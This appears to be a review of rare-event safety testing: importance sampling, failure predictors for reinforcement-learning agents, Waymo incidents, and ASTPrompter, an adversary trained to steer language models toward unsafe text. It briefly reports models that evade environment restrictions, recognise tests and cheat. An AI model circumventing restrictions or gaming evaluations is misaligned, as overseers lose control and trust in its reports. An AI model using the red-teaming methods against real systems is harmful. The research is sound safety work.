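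Each method had 50,000 runs on each of four systems, and the experiment was repeated ten times. The table shows the average size of the error in the estimates, measured against a reference rate from ten million random runs.

| System | Numbers set in each run | Random testing | Cross-entropy | State-dependent proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 20 | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Car at a pedestrian crossing | 500 | 28% | 22% | 9% |
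| Aircraft collision avoidance | 40 | 54% | 26% | 18% |
| F-16 ground-collision avoidance | 1,200 | 74% | 113% | 9% |

The 6% error for the pendulum is within the uncertainty of about 7% in the reference rate, which was estimated from about 200 failures. This experiment therefore could not have demonstrated better accuracy.

### When the weights explode

Small mismatches between the proposal and the base distribution compound over a long sequence. Suppose the proposal shifts one normally distributed disturbance by half a standard deviation, and that disturbance has no effect on whether the car crashes. The shift makes the weights more uneven and increases the number of runs needed by about 28%. Ten such shifts multiply the number by about 12, and 404 multiply it by about 10⁴⁴. A few runs then have enormous weights, and the estimate depends on whether the sample includes one of them.

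This is why O'Kelly and colleagues allowed the average of each of their 404 driving-style numbers to move by no more than 0.01. The limit kept the weights stable and the simulated drivers reasonably humanlike, but also restricted how dangerous the traffic could become. Feng and colleagues avoided the problem by changing probabilities only at critical moments. In *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how companies test self-driving systems, engineers reported that they already use similar rare-event methods but named the large number of variables as a key limitation.

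### Estimates that are too low without warning

A proposal that misses a type of failure causes a more dangerous error, because the results can look precise. In the left-turn example, suppose the search has found only the red-light crash. The proposal makes that crash happen in 30% of runs and otherwise draws from ordinary traffic. A thousand runs would produce about 300 red-light crashes and an estimate of 4 in a million, with a standard error of about 5%, even though the true rate is 14.01 in a million.

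The method is still unbiased. A cyclist crash has a 0.7% chance of occurring in the thousand runs, and its weight of 1.43 would raise the estimate to about 1,430 in a million. Averaged over many repetitions, these rare overestimates exactly cancel the usual underestimates. But a tester who runs the experiment once will almost certainly get the low figure, with no sign in the data that it is wrong.

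Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, proved that this can happen in a simple case with two failure regions and a proposal centred on one of them. They also tested the cross-entropy method on a two-dimensional problem whose answer they could calculate. With a single bell curve as the proposal, the method found only one of the two important regions, and its estimates were about 50% too low even though the reported error was usually below 5%. A proposal with two bell curves performed well, but testers don't normally know how many regions to allow for. When failures lay in every direction in a five-dimensional problem, even 75 bell curves gave estimates that were too low.

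The same thing happened with the pendulum. The cross-entropy method found falls in only one of the two directions, so its estimates averaged 54% below the reference rate. The estimates varied so little between repetitions that they could easily have been mistaken for accurate ones.

O'Kelly and colleagues' highway results also show hints of the problem. For the camera system, the cross-entropy estimates were lower than the random-testing estimates at all four thresholds. At 0.24 seconds, the cross-entropy estimate was 190 ± 31 per million and the random-testing estimate was 432 ± 90. The four comparisons use the same runs, so they could all reflect one chance difference. A longer random test might have settled the question, but the researchers didn't run one.

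Training can even encourage this error. Feng and colleagues tried collecting their training data from the traffic the network was currently producing. The crash rate rose during training, which looked like progress, but the estimates were too low. If the network stops producing a certain type of crash, it gets no more data about it, and its estimates appear less variable. They solved this by collecting all the training data with a fixed policy that made the dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time.

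Arief and colleagues calculate an upper limit on the probability of failure instead of estimating it directly. They use test results to draw a region that must contain every failure, then estimate the probability of that region. This assumes that any disturbance more extreme than one that causes a failure will also cause a failure. The assumption held approximately in their test of one car following another, where harder braking by the car in front made a crash more likely. It doesn't hold for a left turn if the software waits whenever an oncoming car is very fast, because a moderate speed can then be more dangerous than a high one.

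*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) derives error bounds that hold for a finite number of runs. Standard inequalities, such as Hoeffding's, require an upper bound on the weights. If the proposal almost never produces some type of crash, that bound is so high that the guarantee becomes useless. Researchers who estimate rare failures of language models face the same problem. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that a proposal can produce many more failures than the original model and still give a poor estimate if it neglects some of the ways that model fails.

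### Errors in the traffic model

Importance sampling can't correct errors in the base distribution, but testers can check how much an assumption matters by replacing p(x) in the weights and recalculating the rate from the same runs. This works only if the old proposal still covers the important failures. In the left-turn example, doubling the probability that a driver runs a red light would raise the estimate from 14.01 to 18.01 per million.

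The recordings from Interstate 80 contain only human drivers, so they don't show how people react to a self-driving car. They also contain little data on the rare behaviour that causes crashes, so the model has to extrapolate where accuracy matters most. Instead of measuring the truck's sensor errors, Warner and colleagues used the most noise a sensor specification would allow. A crash rate calculated from that noise would be closer to a cautious upper limit than to an estimate for the actual truck.

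Even with an inaccurate base distribution, as O'Kelly and colleagues point out, a search can still find dangerous situations for engineers to fix.

### Why the reported gains aren't comparable

The published acceleration factors range from 2 to more than 100,000, but they measure different things.

| Experiment | Gain | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| O'Kelly and colleagues | 2–20 times | Dangerous events per run, excluding the runs used for learning |
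| O'Kelly and colleagues | 10–300 times per processor | Speed compared with driving on real roads |
| Feng and colleagues, highway | 20,000 times | Crashes per run |
| Feng and colleagues, highway | 2,100 times | Runs needed for a given precision, excluding training |
| Feng and colleagues, test tracks | 160,000–180,000 times | Runs needed for a given precision, with simplified traffic |
| Moss and colleagues | About 95 times | Failures found per run |

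With 1,000 processors, O'Kelly and colleagues' upper estimate of the speedup would be 300,000-fold, although most of that would come from the added processors. Feng and colleagues report two figures for the same highway experiment that differ almost tenfold.

The gain also depends on how rare the failure is, because random testing needs more runs as failures get rarer. If another method needs 10,000 runs regardless of the rate, its gain over random testing will be ten times larger for a car that crashes a tenth as often. This may partly explain why Feng and colleagues' gain was smaller for 25-kilometre trips, in which a crash is more likely than in 400 metres.

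Leaving training out of the comparison is reasonable if testers reuse the trained traffic on many versions of a car, but not if they must retrain it for each version. A fair comparison would give every method the same car, base distribution, definition of failure and total number of runs, including those used for learning, and would check the estimates against a long random test. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer's experiment comes closest, but its failures occurred 2 to 7 times in 100,000 runs, often enough for random testing to supply the reference rate. If failures occurred once in a billion runs, a similar check would take hundreds of billions of runs.

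## DeepMind's failure predictor trained on weaker agents

The cross-entropy method needs a score that ranks some harmless runs as closer to failure than others. Uesato and colleagues used no such score for their simulated humanoid, and its falls were too rare to learn from. They therefore used the failures of earlier, less reliable versions of the same program to train a *failure predictor*, a neural network that estimates how likely each starting condition is to end in failure.

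Developers can collect those failures without running extra tests. A program that learns by reinforcement learning, called an *agent*, attempts its task hundreds of thousands of times during training, and its developers can log every attempt.

### Learning from earlier versions

The DeepMind team used two tasks. In the first, the agent drives a car round a track in a racing game, the tester chooses the shape of the track, and hitting a wall counts as a failure. In the second, the agent controls a humanoid's joints, the tester chooses the standing pose it starts from, and a fall counts as a failure. Adaptive stress testing sets disturbances at every step, but here the tester sets only the initial conditions. Chance can affect what happens afterwards, so each track or pose has a probability of failure instead of a fixed outcome.

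The predictor learned to predict whether a logged attempt failed from its starting conditions, the agent's stage of training, and the amount of random noise the training procedure had added to the agent's actions. The team left out early training, when the agent failed very often, and kept the last 150,000 driving attempts and the last 200,000 humanoid attempts.

Because the earlier versions fail more often, the predictor usually overestimates the final agent's risk. This does little harm if it gets the relative risks of different starts right. Suppose the probability of failure is g(x) × h(v), where g(x) is the difficulty of start x and h(v) is the weakness of version v. An early version that fails 20 times as often as the final agent provides 20 times as many failures from which to learn g. The final agent's h remains hard to learn, but an error in h multiplies every start's predicted risk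 by the same number, so it changes neither the ranking of the starts nor the proportions in which the tester samples them. An error in g is more serious because it makes the tester sample the wrong starts.

### Search and estimation

To find a failure, the team drew 1,000 tracks or 10,000 poses from the base distribution, ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this with a new draw until the agent failed. With a perfect predictor, the quickest method would be to run the riskiest track or pose repeatedly. New draws keep the search from getting stuck if the predictor is badly wrong about one track or pose.

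The team estimated the failure probability with importance sampling, choosing each start in proportion to its ordinary probability times the square root of its predicted risk. Suppose 1% of starts are hard and fail 1% of the time, while the rest fail one time in a million. The square roots are 0.1 and 0.001, so each hard start is weighted 100 times as heavily as an ordinary one. Ordinary starts are 99 times as common, so the hard ones receive about half the tests.

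| | Random testing | Proposal uses the square root of risk | Proposal uses the risk itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tests on hard starts | 1% | 50% | 99% |
| Failures per million tests | 101 | About 5,000 | About 9,900 |
| Runs needed for equal accuracy | 26 times as many | 1 | 26 times as many |

With the square root, failures appear about 50 times as often as in random testing, and an equally accurate estimate takes about 1/26 as many runs. Using the risk itself would produce nearly twice as many failures, but the estimate would be no more accurate than one from random testing. Ordinary starts would receive only 1% of the tests, and each of their rare failures would count 10,000 times as much as a failure from a hard start. The estimate would therefore depend heavily on whether the sample included a failure from an ordinary start.

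Uesato and colleagues proved that the square root gives the most precise estimate when the predictor is correct. The ideal proposal in the previous section had no square root because every sequence there had a risk of zero or one, and both numbers equal their own square roots.

To sample from the proposal, the tester draws starts from the base distribution and keeps each with probability equal to the square root of its predicted risk. In the example, this takes about 500 draws per test, which is practical because scoring a start takes almost no computation compared with running the agent.

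### What the predictor saved

The team trained five agents for each task and calculated the average number of runs needed to find each agent's first failure. The table gives the median of the five averages, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

| Task | Failure predictor | Random testing | Replay of training failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 5 (3–11) | 1,000 (200–2,700) | No failures found |
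| Humanoid | 33 (19–56) | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) | 10,000 (9,000–220,000) |

For the humanoid, the typical search time fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes. Training the predictor took another 70 minutes, so the whole process was 61 times faster. For driving, it was 27 times faster.

Replay reruns the starting conditions that caused failures during training, most recent first. It was useless for driving. The team had trained the car on sharper turns than the test tracks contained, so fewer than 20 of the recorded crashes were on tracks that could occur in testing, and the car did not crash again on any of them. For one of the humanoid agents, none of the old failures recurred either, so the team had to fall back on random testing.

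Replay typically needed about 10,000 runs to find a fall, so the final agent could handle nearly all the individual poses that had once led to falls, although the added noise may have caused some of those original falls. The predictor still led to a fall within 33 runs, so it must have learned something more general about which poses are difficult.

The predictor reduced the runs needed to estimate the failure probability by far less than it reduced those needed to find one failure. To have a 95% chance of being within a factor of three of the true rate, the predictor's method needed 750 driving runs instead of 11,000 random ones, a 14-fold reduction. For the humanoid, it needed 15,000 instead of 510,000, a 34-fold reduction. The team checked the estimates against 5 million random driving runs and 20 million humanoid runs, which is good evidence that the predictor hadn't missed a common type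 of failure.

The predictor also helped the team choose among the 50 versions of the humanoid agent, most of which were indistinguishable under random testing. It quickly exposed the weak ones and led the team to a version more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing. The team ran each version 160,000 times and found that reliability rose and fell during training, so simply picking the last version would not have been safe.

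### Whether old failures predict new ones

The method assumes that weak and strong versions of an agent fail in related ways. Uesato and colleagues give mostly indirect evidence for this, namely that the searches and estimates worked on two tasks. They acknowledge that the approach would be insufficient if the final agent's failures looked nothing like those of earlier versions.

*Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) tried the same search method on three other agents. In 100 tests, it found an average of 13 failures in a parking task, 5 in a driving task and 1 with a walking humanoid. Random testing found about 1 in each. An agent that fails once in 100 random tests can fail at most 100 times as often, so gains in the thousands were impossible here, but the humanoid result is still disappointing because the search found about as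 many failures as random testing.

They also trained agents on easier versions of the tasks, to make them better at handling their old failures. Replaying those failures then found 1 failure per 100 tests in parking, 1 in humanoid and 2 in driving, little better than random testing. A predictor trained on how close each training attempt came to failing, combined with a search that gradually modified the starting conditions, found 3, 12 and 10. Near misses can therefore help find new failures when replaying old ones no longer does.

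The most direct test is in *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which took starting points from the training logs of three similar agents and reran them with the final agent. The last two columns below are calculated from the paper's counts and failure rates.

| Task | Starts rerun | Failed before, pass now | Passed before, fail now | Chance of failing now, if failed before | Chance of failing now, if passed before |
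|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 4,547 | 71 | 20 | About 39% | 0.5% |
| Humanoid | 10,658 | 439 | 406 | About 41% | 4% |
| Driving | 5,162 | 227 | 291 | About 62% | 6% |

An earlier failure makes a new one about 10 times as likely in two of the tasks and over 80 times as likely in parking. This partly supports the assumption, but more than half of the humanoid's current failures came from starts that an earlier version had passed. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, because each result comes from a single run and the same start can end differently.

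Xu and colleagues then counted only failures that weren't already in the log. In 50 tests, a group of ten simple predictors found about 3 in parking, 14 with the humanoid and 6 in driving. Random testing found fewer than one each in parking and driving, and no more than four with the humanoid. Their predictor, which simulates how an attempt would unfold instead of judging only its start, found about 7 in parking, 22 with the humanoid and 12 in driving. The extra information it needed was in the logs, which recorded every step of each attempt.

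Testers can also reuse the search strategy, as Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) did in *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation*. They tested ten versions of a simulated car whose blind spot narrowed from 30 degrees to 6. A search that combined strategies from earlier versions with a newly trained one sometimes needed less than a tenth of the usual training. But the blind spot always pointed in the same direction, so the versions were bound to fail in related ways.

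In another experiment, a simulated character had to avoid an opponent in a series of grids with different walls and rewards. The same method needed more training here than starting from scratch. Corso and Kochenderfer fixed this by letting the search learn to adapt each old strategy to the new grid. Retraining only the last layer of the previous search network usually gave worse results than starting from scratch, even when the systems were similar.

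### Weaker language models as guides

There is some evidence that weaker and stronger language models from the same family make similar mistakes. In *CritICL*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) collected wrong answers to mathematics questions from small Qwen and Llama models and had another model label the type of error. Within each family, the most common types appeared in similar proportions in models with 70 billion parameters or more. Three small models combined matched the large one better than any single small model did.

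This is weaker evidence than the rerun of the training logs. Two models can make the same types of error in the same proportions but on different questions, and a failure predictor has to identify which questions a model will get wrong. Mistakes in mathematics are also much more common than the failures Uesato and colleagues were looking for.

A small model can help testers decide which questions to check. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) used a model with 7 billion parameters to select test items for one with 70 billion, then reweighted the results to keep the estimate unbiased. Across four text-classification datasets and several versions of the models, small and large selectors reduced the median estimation error by 32% compared with random selection. The reduction is modest, but they were estimating average performance, which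 random sampling already measures fairly well. The approach could be more useful for rare failures, where expert reviewers would otherwise spend nearly all their time on harmless answers.

Testers can also weaken a model on purpose. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes changing a model's internal activations so that it refuses harmful requests less often, then using the altered model as the proposal for importance sampling. This gave more accurate estimates than sampling from the original model, especially for rarer failures. The method needs no old versions of the model, but it still relies on the altered model producing the kinds of harmful answer that the original would occasionally give.

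### When a new ability brings a new failure

Logs from earlier versions of an agent can't contain failures those versions couldn't produce. If earlier versions of a car never learned to overtake, their logs contain no overtaking crashes, and a predictor trained on those logs may rate an empty oncoming lane as safe. The next version might learn to overtake and crash there.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction in their computing environment. A model trained to work for long periods often kept trying, and sometimes found a way round the restriction. OpenAI's existing tests hadn't captured this behaviour. A predictor trained on the earlier models' records would probably have rated those situations as safe, because those models had always stopped.

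A failure predictor can misjudge unfamiliar starts even when the agent has gained no new ability. When Xu and colleagues tested a simple predictor on parking slots missing from its training data, it rated a failing start as riskier than a passing one only 43% of the time, which is worse than chance. Uesato and colleagues' humanoid predictor reduced this problem by raising its risk estimates for poses unlike any in the log. That adjustment doesn't help when a familiar start becomes dangerous because the agent has changed.

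If a new ability moved the hard starts in the earlier example to a different 1%, half of the tests would still go to the old 1%, and the estimate would need about twice as many runs as random testing. If the predictor rated the newly dangerous starts as even safer than the others, the estimate could need far more runs, and a single estimate would probably be too low.

Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the predictor and using the random estimate if those tests find several failures. This takes at most about twice as many runs as random testing alone, but it gives little protection against a new failure that occurs once in 110,000 runs, because random testing would probably miss it too.

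Another option is to reuse old situations without relying on old failures. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues gave a new model conversations from its predecessor's users and examined its replies. They found that this would have revealed a new form of cheating in GPT-5.1 before its release. Because the new model writes the replies, its failures can show up even where its predecessor behaved well, as long as the old conversations include situations where the new ability matters.

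## Robotaxi failures that simulation did and did not anticipate

Uesato and colleagues' humanoid existed only in a simulator, so a failure there was a real failure of the system. A self-driving car has to work on real roads, where some failures found in simulation may never happen, and simulation may miss others that do. A small track experiment shows how often simulated failures recur with a real car. The best public evidence of what simulation misses comes from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, which has the largest record of driverless operation.

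### Simulated failures on a real track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, built a detailed virtual copy of a test site in Concord, California. They simulated a car turning right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed, hesitated in the road and walked on. The car ran Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. The tests varied when the pedestrian set off, how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating, and how long the hesitation lasted. The researchers counted a run as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other.

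About 2% of the 1,294 simulated runs were unsafe. The researchers picked seven cases and repeated them with a real Lincoln saloon and a pedestrian dummy on a motorised platform.

| Cases chosen | Result in simulation | Runs on the track | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 failures | Unsafe | 8 | 5 |
| 3 marginal cases | Safe, but close to failing cases | 10 | 1 |
| 2 clear successes | Safe | 5 | 0 |

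On the track, five of the eight runs (62.5%) of scenarios that had failed in simulation were unsafe, including one collision, while 93.3% of the runs of scenarios that had succeeded in simulation were safe. If simulation and track results were unrelated, a difference this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. But because only eight runs tested simulated failures, the true share that recur on the track could be anywhere from about 25% to 90%.

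Even with the 93.3% figure, the simulator could miss most real failures, because nearly all cases succeed in simulation. Of 1,000 cases from this scenario, about 20 would fail in simulation, and 12 or 13 of those would also fail on the track. If the other 980 failed on the track one time in 15, they would add about 65 failures. That number is probably too high, because the one unsafe run came from a case the researchers had chosen for being close to failure. Five runs of the clear successes are too few to show by how much.

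The researchers drew their simulated cases at random from fixed ranges, so the experiment tested the simulator more than it tested any search method. Failures from a steered search might recur less often, because if an error in the simulator makes some crashes too easy, a search rewarded for crashes will tend to find them.

Results also varied between track runs of the same case. In one marginal case, the closest approach ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five runs. Someone had to start the dummy by hand when a countdown ended, and satellite positioning errors may have shifted the car's starting point. Even repeated simulations with identical settings gave different paths, because of variable timing in Apollo or in its connection to the simulator. Language models can recognise a test, which is another reason their behaviour may differ between testing and use.

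In the run that ended in a collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In four of the other five unsafe runs, it switched between giving way and going first. Engineers can work on these faults, and the simulator made finding them much less work. Eight people needed half a day to set up the track and another half day for about 25 runs. If 2% of randomly chosen runs were unsafe, a day of random testing would have a 60% chance of showing no failures.

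Every case on the track came from the simulator, however, so the experiment could not reveal a situation that the simulator left out.

### How Waymo uses simulation

The simplest simulation replays a recorded drive with new software, and the other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls such replay insufficient and argues for simulations in which the surrounding traffic reacts to the car.

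Waymo (2026) describes the Waymo World Model, a generative model that produces camera and lidar data for such simulations. Engineers can rerun a recorded drive with the car taking a different route, rearrange the road or the other road users, or change the weather. They can also describe a new scene in words. Waymo's published examples include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac. An event on the road can also become a new test, as in one simulation that begins with a real encounter with a wrong-way vehicle and continues with generated images.

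Waymo has also built a model of a human driver, called ReD, to help its cars avoid accidents. *Waymo Made A Virtual Human Driver To Improve Its Robotaxis* (Dent, 2026) reports that the company compares ReD to a crash dummy for behaviour. Such a model can provide a standard for judging the car, as the careful driver did in Xiao and colleagues' experiments.

Another program, the Critic, reviews the millions of miles the fleet drives each week and tens of billions of miles in simulation. It looks for unsafe, illegal or uncomfortable driving, so that engineers can spend their time on the hardest cases.

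None of these published practices is adaptive search. Replays use fixed scenarios, and engineers choose how to alter them and which new scenes to generate. Reactive traffic responds to the car but isn't designed to make it fail, and the Critic judges a run but doesn't choose the next one. Waymo could easily use the Critic's judgements to steer a search, much as falsification tools use robustness. It may already do so privately, since *From Research to Practice* reports that engineers at self-driving companies said they use rare-event methods.

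### What the crash record covers

Waymo calculates that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). In an earlier comparison, Waymo reported 80% fewer crashes with injuries and 91% fewer with serious injuries (BGR, *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*).

These gaps are probably too large to be due to chance, but their exact size depends on which human drivers Waymo compares its cars with. A fair comparison needs people driving on similar roads in similar conditions. Waymo allowed its cars on freeways in only five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

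Deaths are still too rare for a useful comparison between Waymo's cars and human drivers. Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles by September 2026, and human driving over that distance would lead to only about three deaths.

A crash rate also leaves out dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) quotes the company's chief safety officer announcing a recall while pointing out that Waymo had 12 times fewer pedestrian injury crashes than human drivers. Waymo could have a good crash record and still need the recall, because passing a stopped school bus seldom injures anyone.

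### School buses

Texas drivers must stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus showing its stop signals. In September 2025, Waymo's cars began to stop for buses and then drive on while the stop arm was still out. Waymo explained why in its recall filing to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software already had a feature meant to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus and needing to move.

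Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. A search that counted only collisions as failures would have treated all 12 events as successes. A distance score would have helped little, because a car can pass a bus illegally when no child is near it. The search could instead define failure as the car moving off before the bus retracts its stop arm, which a computer could easily check.

Nothing in the filing suggests that the failure required an improbable series of disturbances. Rerunning earlier school bus encounters with the August software might have exposed it, just as Williams and colleagues' replayed conversations would have exposed a new form of cheating in GPT-5.1. Waymo doesn't explain in the filing why its tests missed the problem. The simulated buses may have driven off before the car could decide that it was blocking them.

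The problem came to light on the road, when Waymo's monitoring picked up an event on 22 September in which a car slowed to 5 miles per hour and then passed a bus. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. NHTSA opened its own investigation on 17 October because of media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. School officials in Austin then reported at least three more cases (The Washington Times, 2025). A year later, NHTSA began reviewing whether the update was adequate. Most of the incidents under review happened after the update (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Waymo told reporters that it had received no school bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle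 enquête sur Waymo*, 2026). But that period includes the summer holidays, and police don't cite every car that passes a bus. They issued no citation for the 22 September event, for example.

At least one of the later cases had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a car in Austin stopped for a bus and asked a remote assistant whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the event from video evidence. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so human drivers make this mistake too.

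A simulator that contains only the car and the traffic can't produce this failure. The stress tests of ACAS X had the same gap, because their simulated pilots always obeyed after a fixed delay. To find such cases, testers would have to make the assistant's answer one of the disturbances and estimate how often assistants are wrong.

### Closed freeway lanes

In April 2026, Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones on Phoenix freeways six times, five of them on one day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the cars entered construction zones because they gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to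 recognise the zones, or both.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again, updated the software on all 3,871 affected cars in June, and resumed freeway trips. This fix also failed to prevent closed-lane incidents. Rivers reports eight more between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. Around the same time, a car briefly drove onto the shoulder to overtake police who were holding back traffic with a rolling roadblock. A video of the attempt spread widely online, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide and recalled 4,488 cars. The recall remedy, for now, is to keep them off freeways.

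The closed-lane incidents in October and November caused no collisions or injuries. Whether a crash-based search could have found the problem depends on what the testers put in the simulated closed lane. If there are workers in it, the distance to the nearest worker shrinks once the car enters, and the search can continue from there to a collision. If the lane is empty, the search rates driving in it as safe as driving on any other clear stretch of road.

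Of Waymo's recent failures, this is probably the one where adaptive search could have helped most. The May incidents seem to have involved an awkward combination of cones and other hazards, and a search could vary the positions of both. The search's definition of failure would still have to include entering a closed lane.

The incidents also came in clusters, with five, seven and three on single days. Waymo's cars run much the same software, so a road layout that causes one car to fail is likely to cause the next to fail too. But the formulas in the first section assume that every mile is an independent trial. In these cases, the unusual layout may be rare, but any car that meets it is quite likely to fail. Testers would then learn little more from a hundred cars passing through one construction zone than from a few, and would learn more if the cars passed through a hundred different zones.

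### Floodwater and hand signals

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected the water and slowed down but kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The Washington Times (2026) reports that the flood, in San Antonio, swept the car away.

Two months earlier, Waymo had published a simulation of a cul-de-sac under stagnant floodwater with furniture floating in it. The simulator could therefore produce images of a flood, and the real car recognised the water but drove on. A search for collisions with other road users would have missed this mistake. To test for it, either the simulator has to model how deep and fast the water is and whether it can carry a car away, or testers have to count driving into any potentially impassable water as a failure.

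Waymo responded the same day by restricting where and when its cars could operate, to keep them off faster roads with a high risk of flooding. This makes a car less likely to encounter a flood but doesn't change how it responds to one. The company was still developing a final remedy when it filed the recall in May.

In August 2026, Waymo gave a police officer directing traffic by hand as an example of a scene its cars must be able to interpret. In November, it recalled its whole fleet because its cars had failed to stay stopped for such signals, although it had already fixed the software. In both cases, Waymo had thought of the general situation before the recall, but its cars still handled some versions of it wrongly.

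Crash-based tests are better suited to finding accidents like one on 23 January 2026 in Santa Monica, California. A Waymo car struck and slightly injured a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school (NHTSA, 2026). Koren and colleagues' pedestrian search could generate a similar pedestrian path if its simulator included parked vehicles that hide people from the car's sensors.

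### Rare failures and missing ones

Adaptive search is useful when the simulator can produce a failure but random testing rarely does. It doesn't help if the testers' definition of failure excludes the outcome, or if the simulator lacks something the failure requires. The table lists the minimum probably needed to reproduce each of Waymo's failures.

| Incident | What the simulator must be able to vary | What must count as a failure |
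|---|---|---|
| School buses, autumn 2025 | How long a bus waits with its stop arm out | Moving off before the arm retracts |
| School bus, 12 January 2026 | The remote assistant's answer, including a wrong one | Moving off before the arm retracts |
| Closed freeway lanes | The positions of cones, signs and other hazards | Entering a closed lane |
| Rolling roadblock | Police vehicles that deliberately hold back traffic | Trying to overtake them |
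| Flooded road | The depth and speed of the water | Entering water that could carry the car away |

If the simulator can't produce a condition, the base distribution in effect gives it zero probability. A longer search will never reach it, and importance sampling will leave it out of the estimated failure rate. Suppose simulations give a rate of one failure per 10 million miles, but on the road the cars also meet a condition missing from the simulator once every million miles and fail in half of those encounters. The true rate is then about six failures per 10 million miles. A more efficient search or a more precise estimate using the same simulator would still give one failure per 10 million miles.

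After an incident, testers can recreate it in the simulator to find out why their tests missed it. If the simulated car makes the same mistake, the simulator was good enough, and the testers either hadn't tried that situation or hadn't counted the result as a failure. If the simulated car behaves well every time, the simulator is probably missing something.

Fremont and colleagues re-ran four of their track tests in simulation, setting the pedestrian's movements to match those in the real run. The simulated paths looked broadly like the real ones, but they differed by between 5 and 11 metres or seconds on a measure of the worst mismatch in position or timing. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator didn't properly model a slight uphill slope. The researchers concluded that the simulator wasn't yet accurate enough to support guarantees about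 the real car.

Recreating incidents improves the simulator only after something has gone wrong on the road. As Waymo has spread to 15 US cities, its cars have kept meeting new situations that they aren't prepared for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). When testers know that the simulator can't yet represent a condition, keeping the cars away from it is safer than relying on simulated tests that found no failures. Waymo has done this for flood-prone roads and freeways, although it means offering fewer trips.

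## ASTPrompter, a version of adaptive stress testing for language models

Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied adaptive stress testing (AST) directly to language models in *ASTPrompter*. They trained one model to steer another towards unsafe text while keeping to wording that the tested model itself would be likely to produce. Kochenderfer, one of the six authors, also co-wrote the ACAS X and pedestrian-crossing studies.

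Automated searches for harmful output often produce strings of words that nobody would type. Hardy and colleagues wanted likely text instead because it is harder for filters to catch, more likely to come up in ordinary use, and more useful as a training example of what to avoid. They included likelihood in the reward because discarding unlikely results afterwards would take a lot of computation.

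### From manoeuvres to passages of text

Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a passage gives the model's probability for the whole passage, whoever wrote it. Each part of AST therefore has a counterpart in text.

| Part of AST | ACAS X tests | ASTPrompter |
|---|---|---|
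| System under test | The collision avoidance system | A language model |
| State | Positions and motion of the aircraft | The text so far |
| Disturbance | One second of pilots' manoeuvres | A passage added by the adversary, a second language model |
| Failure event | A near mid-air collision | Text that a judge model rates as unsafe |
| Likelihood | Density under a model built from radar data | The tested model's own probability for the passage |

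A test starts with a snippet of ordinary conversation. The adversary adds a passage, the tested model continues it, and the two alternate for three rounds. The judge is Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. It can run on the researchers' own computers, so it can score text throughout training.

### The reward

The adversary's reward in each round is

R = α × U(reply) + ζ × U(passage and reply) + γ × log p(passage) / length

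U is the judge's probability, from 0 to 1, that the text is unsafe. p(passage) is the probability the tested model assigns to the adversary's passage given the text so far. The length is the number of tokens. The weights α, ζ and γ set how much each term counts.

The last term is −γ times the logarithm of the passage's *perplexity*, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens to which the model assigns probability p, perplexity is exp(−(log p) / N). A perplexity of 20 means that the model gave the actual tokens a geometric mean probability of 1 in 20.

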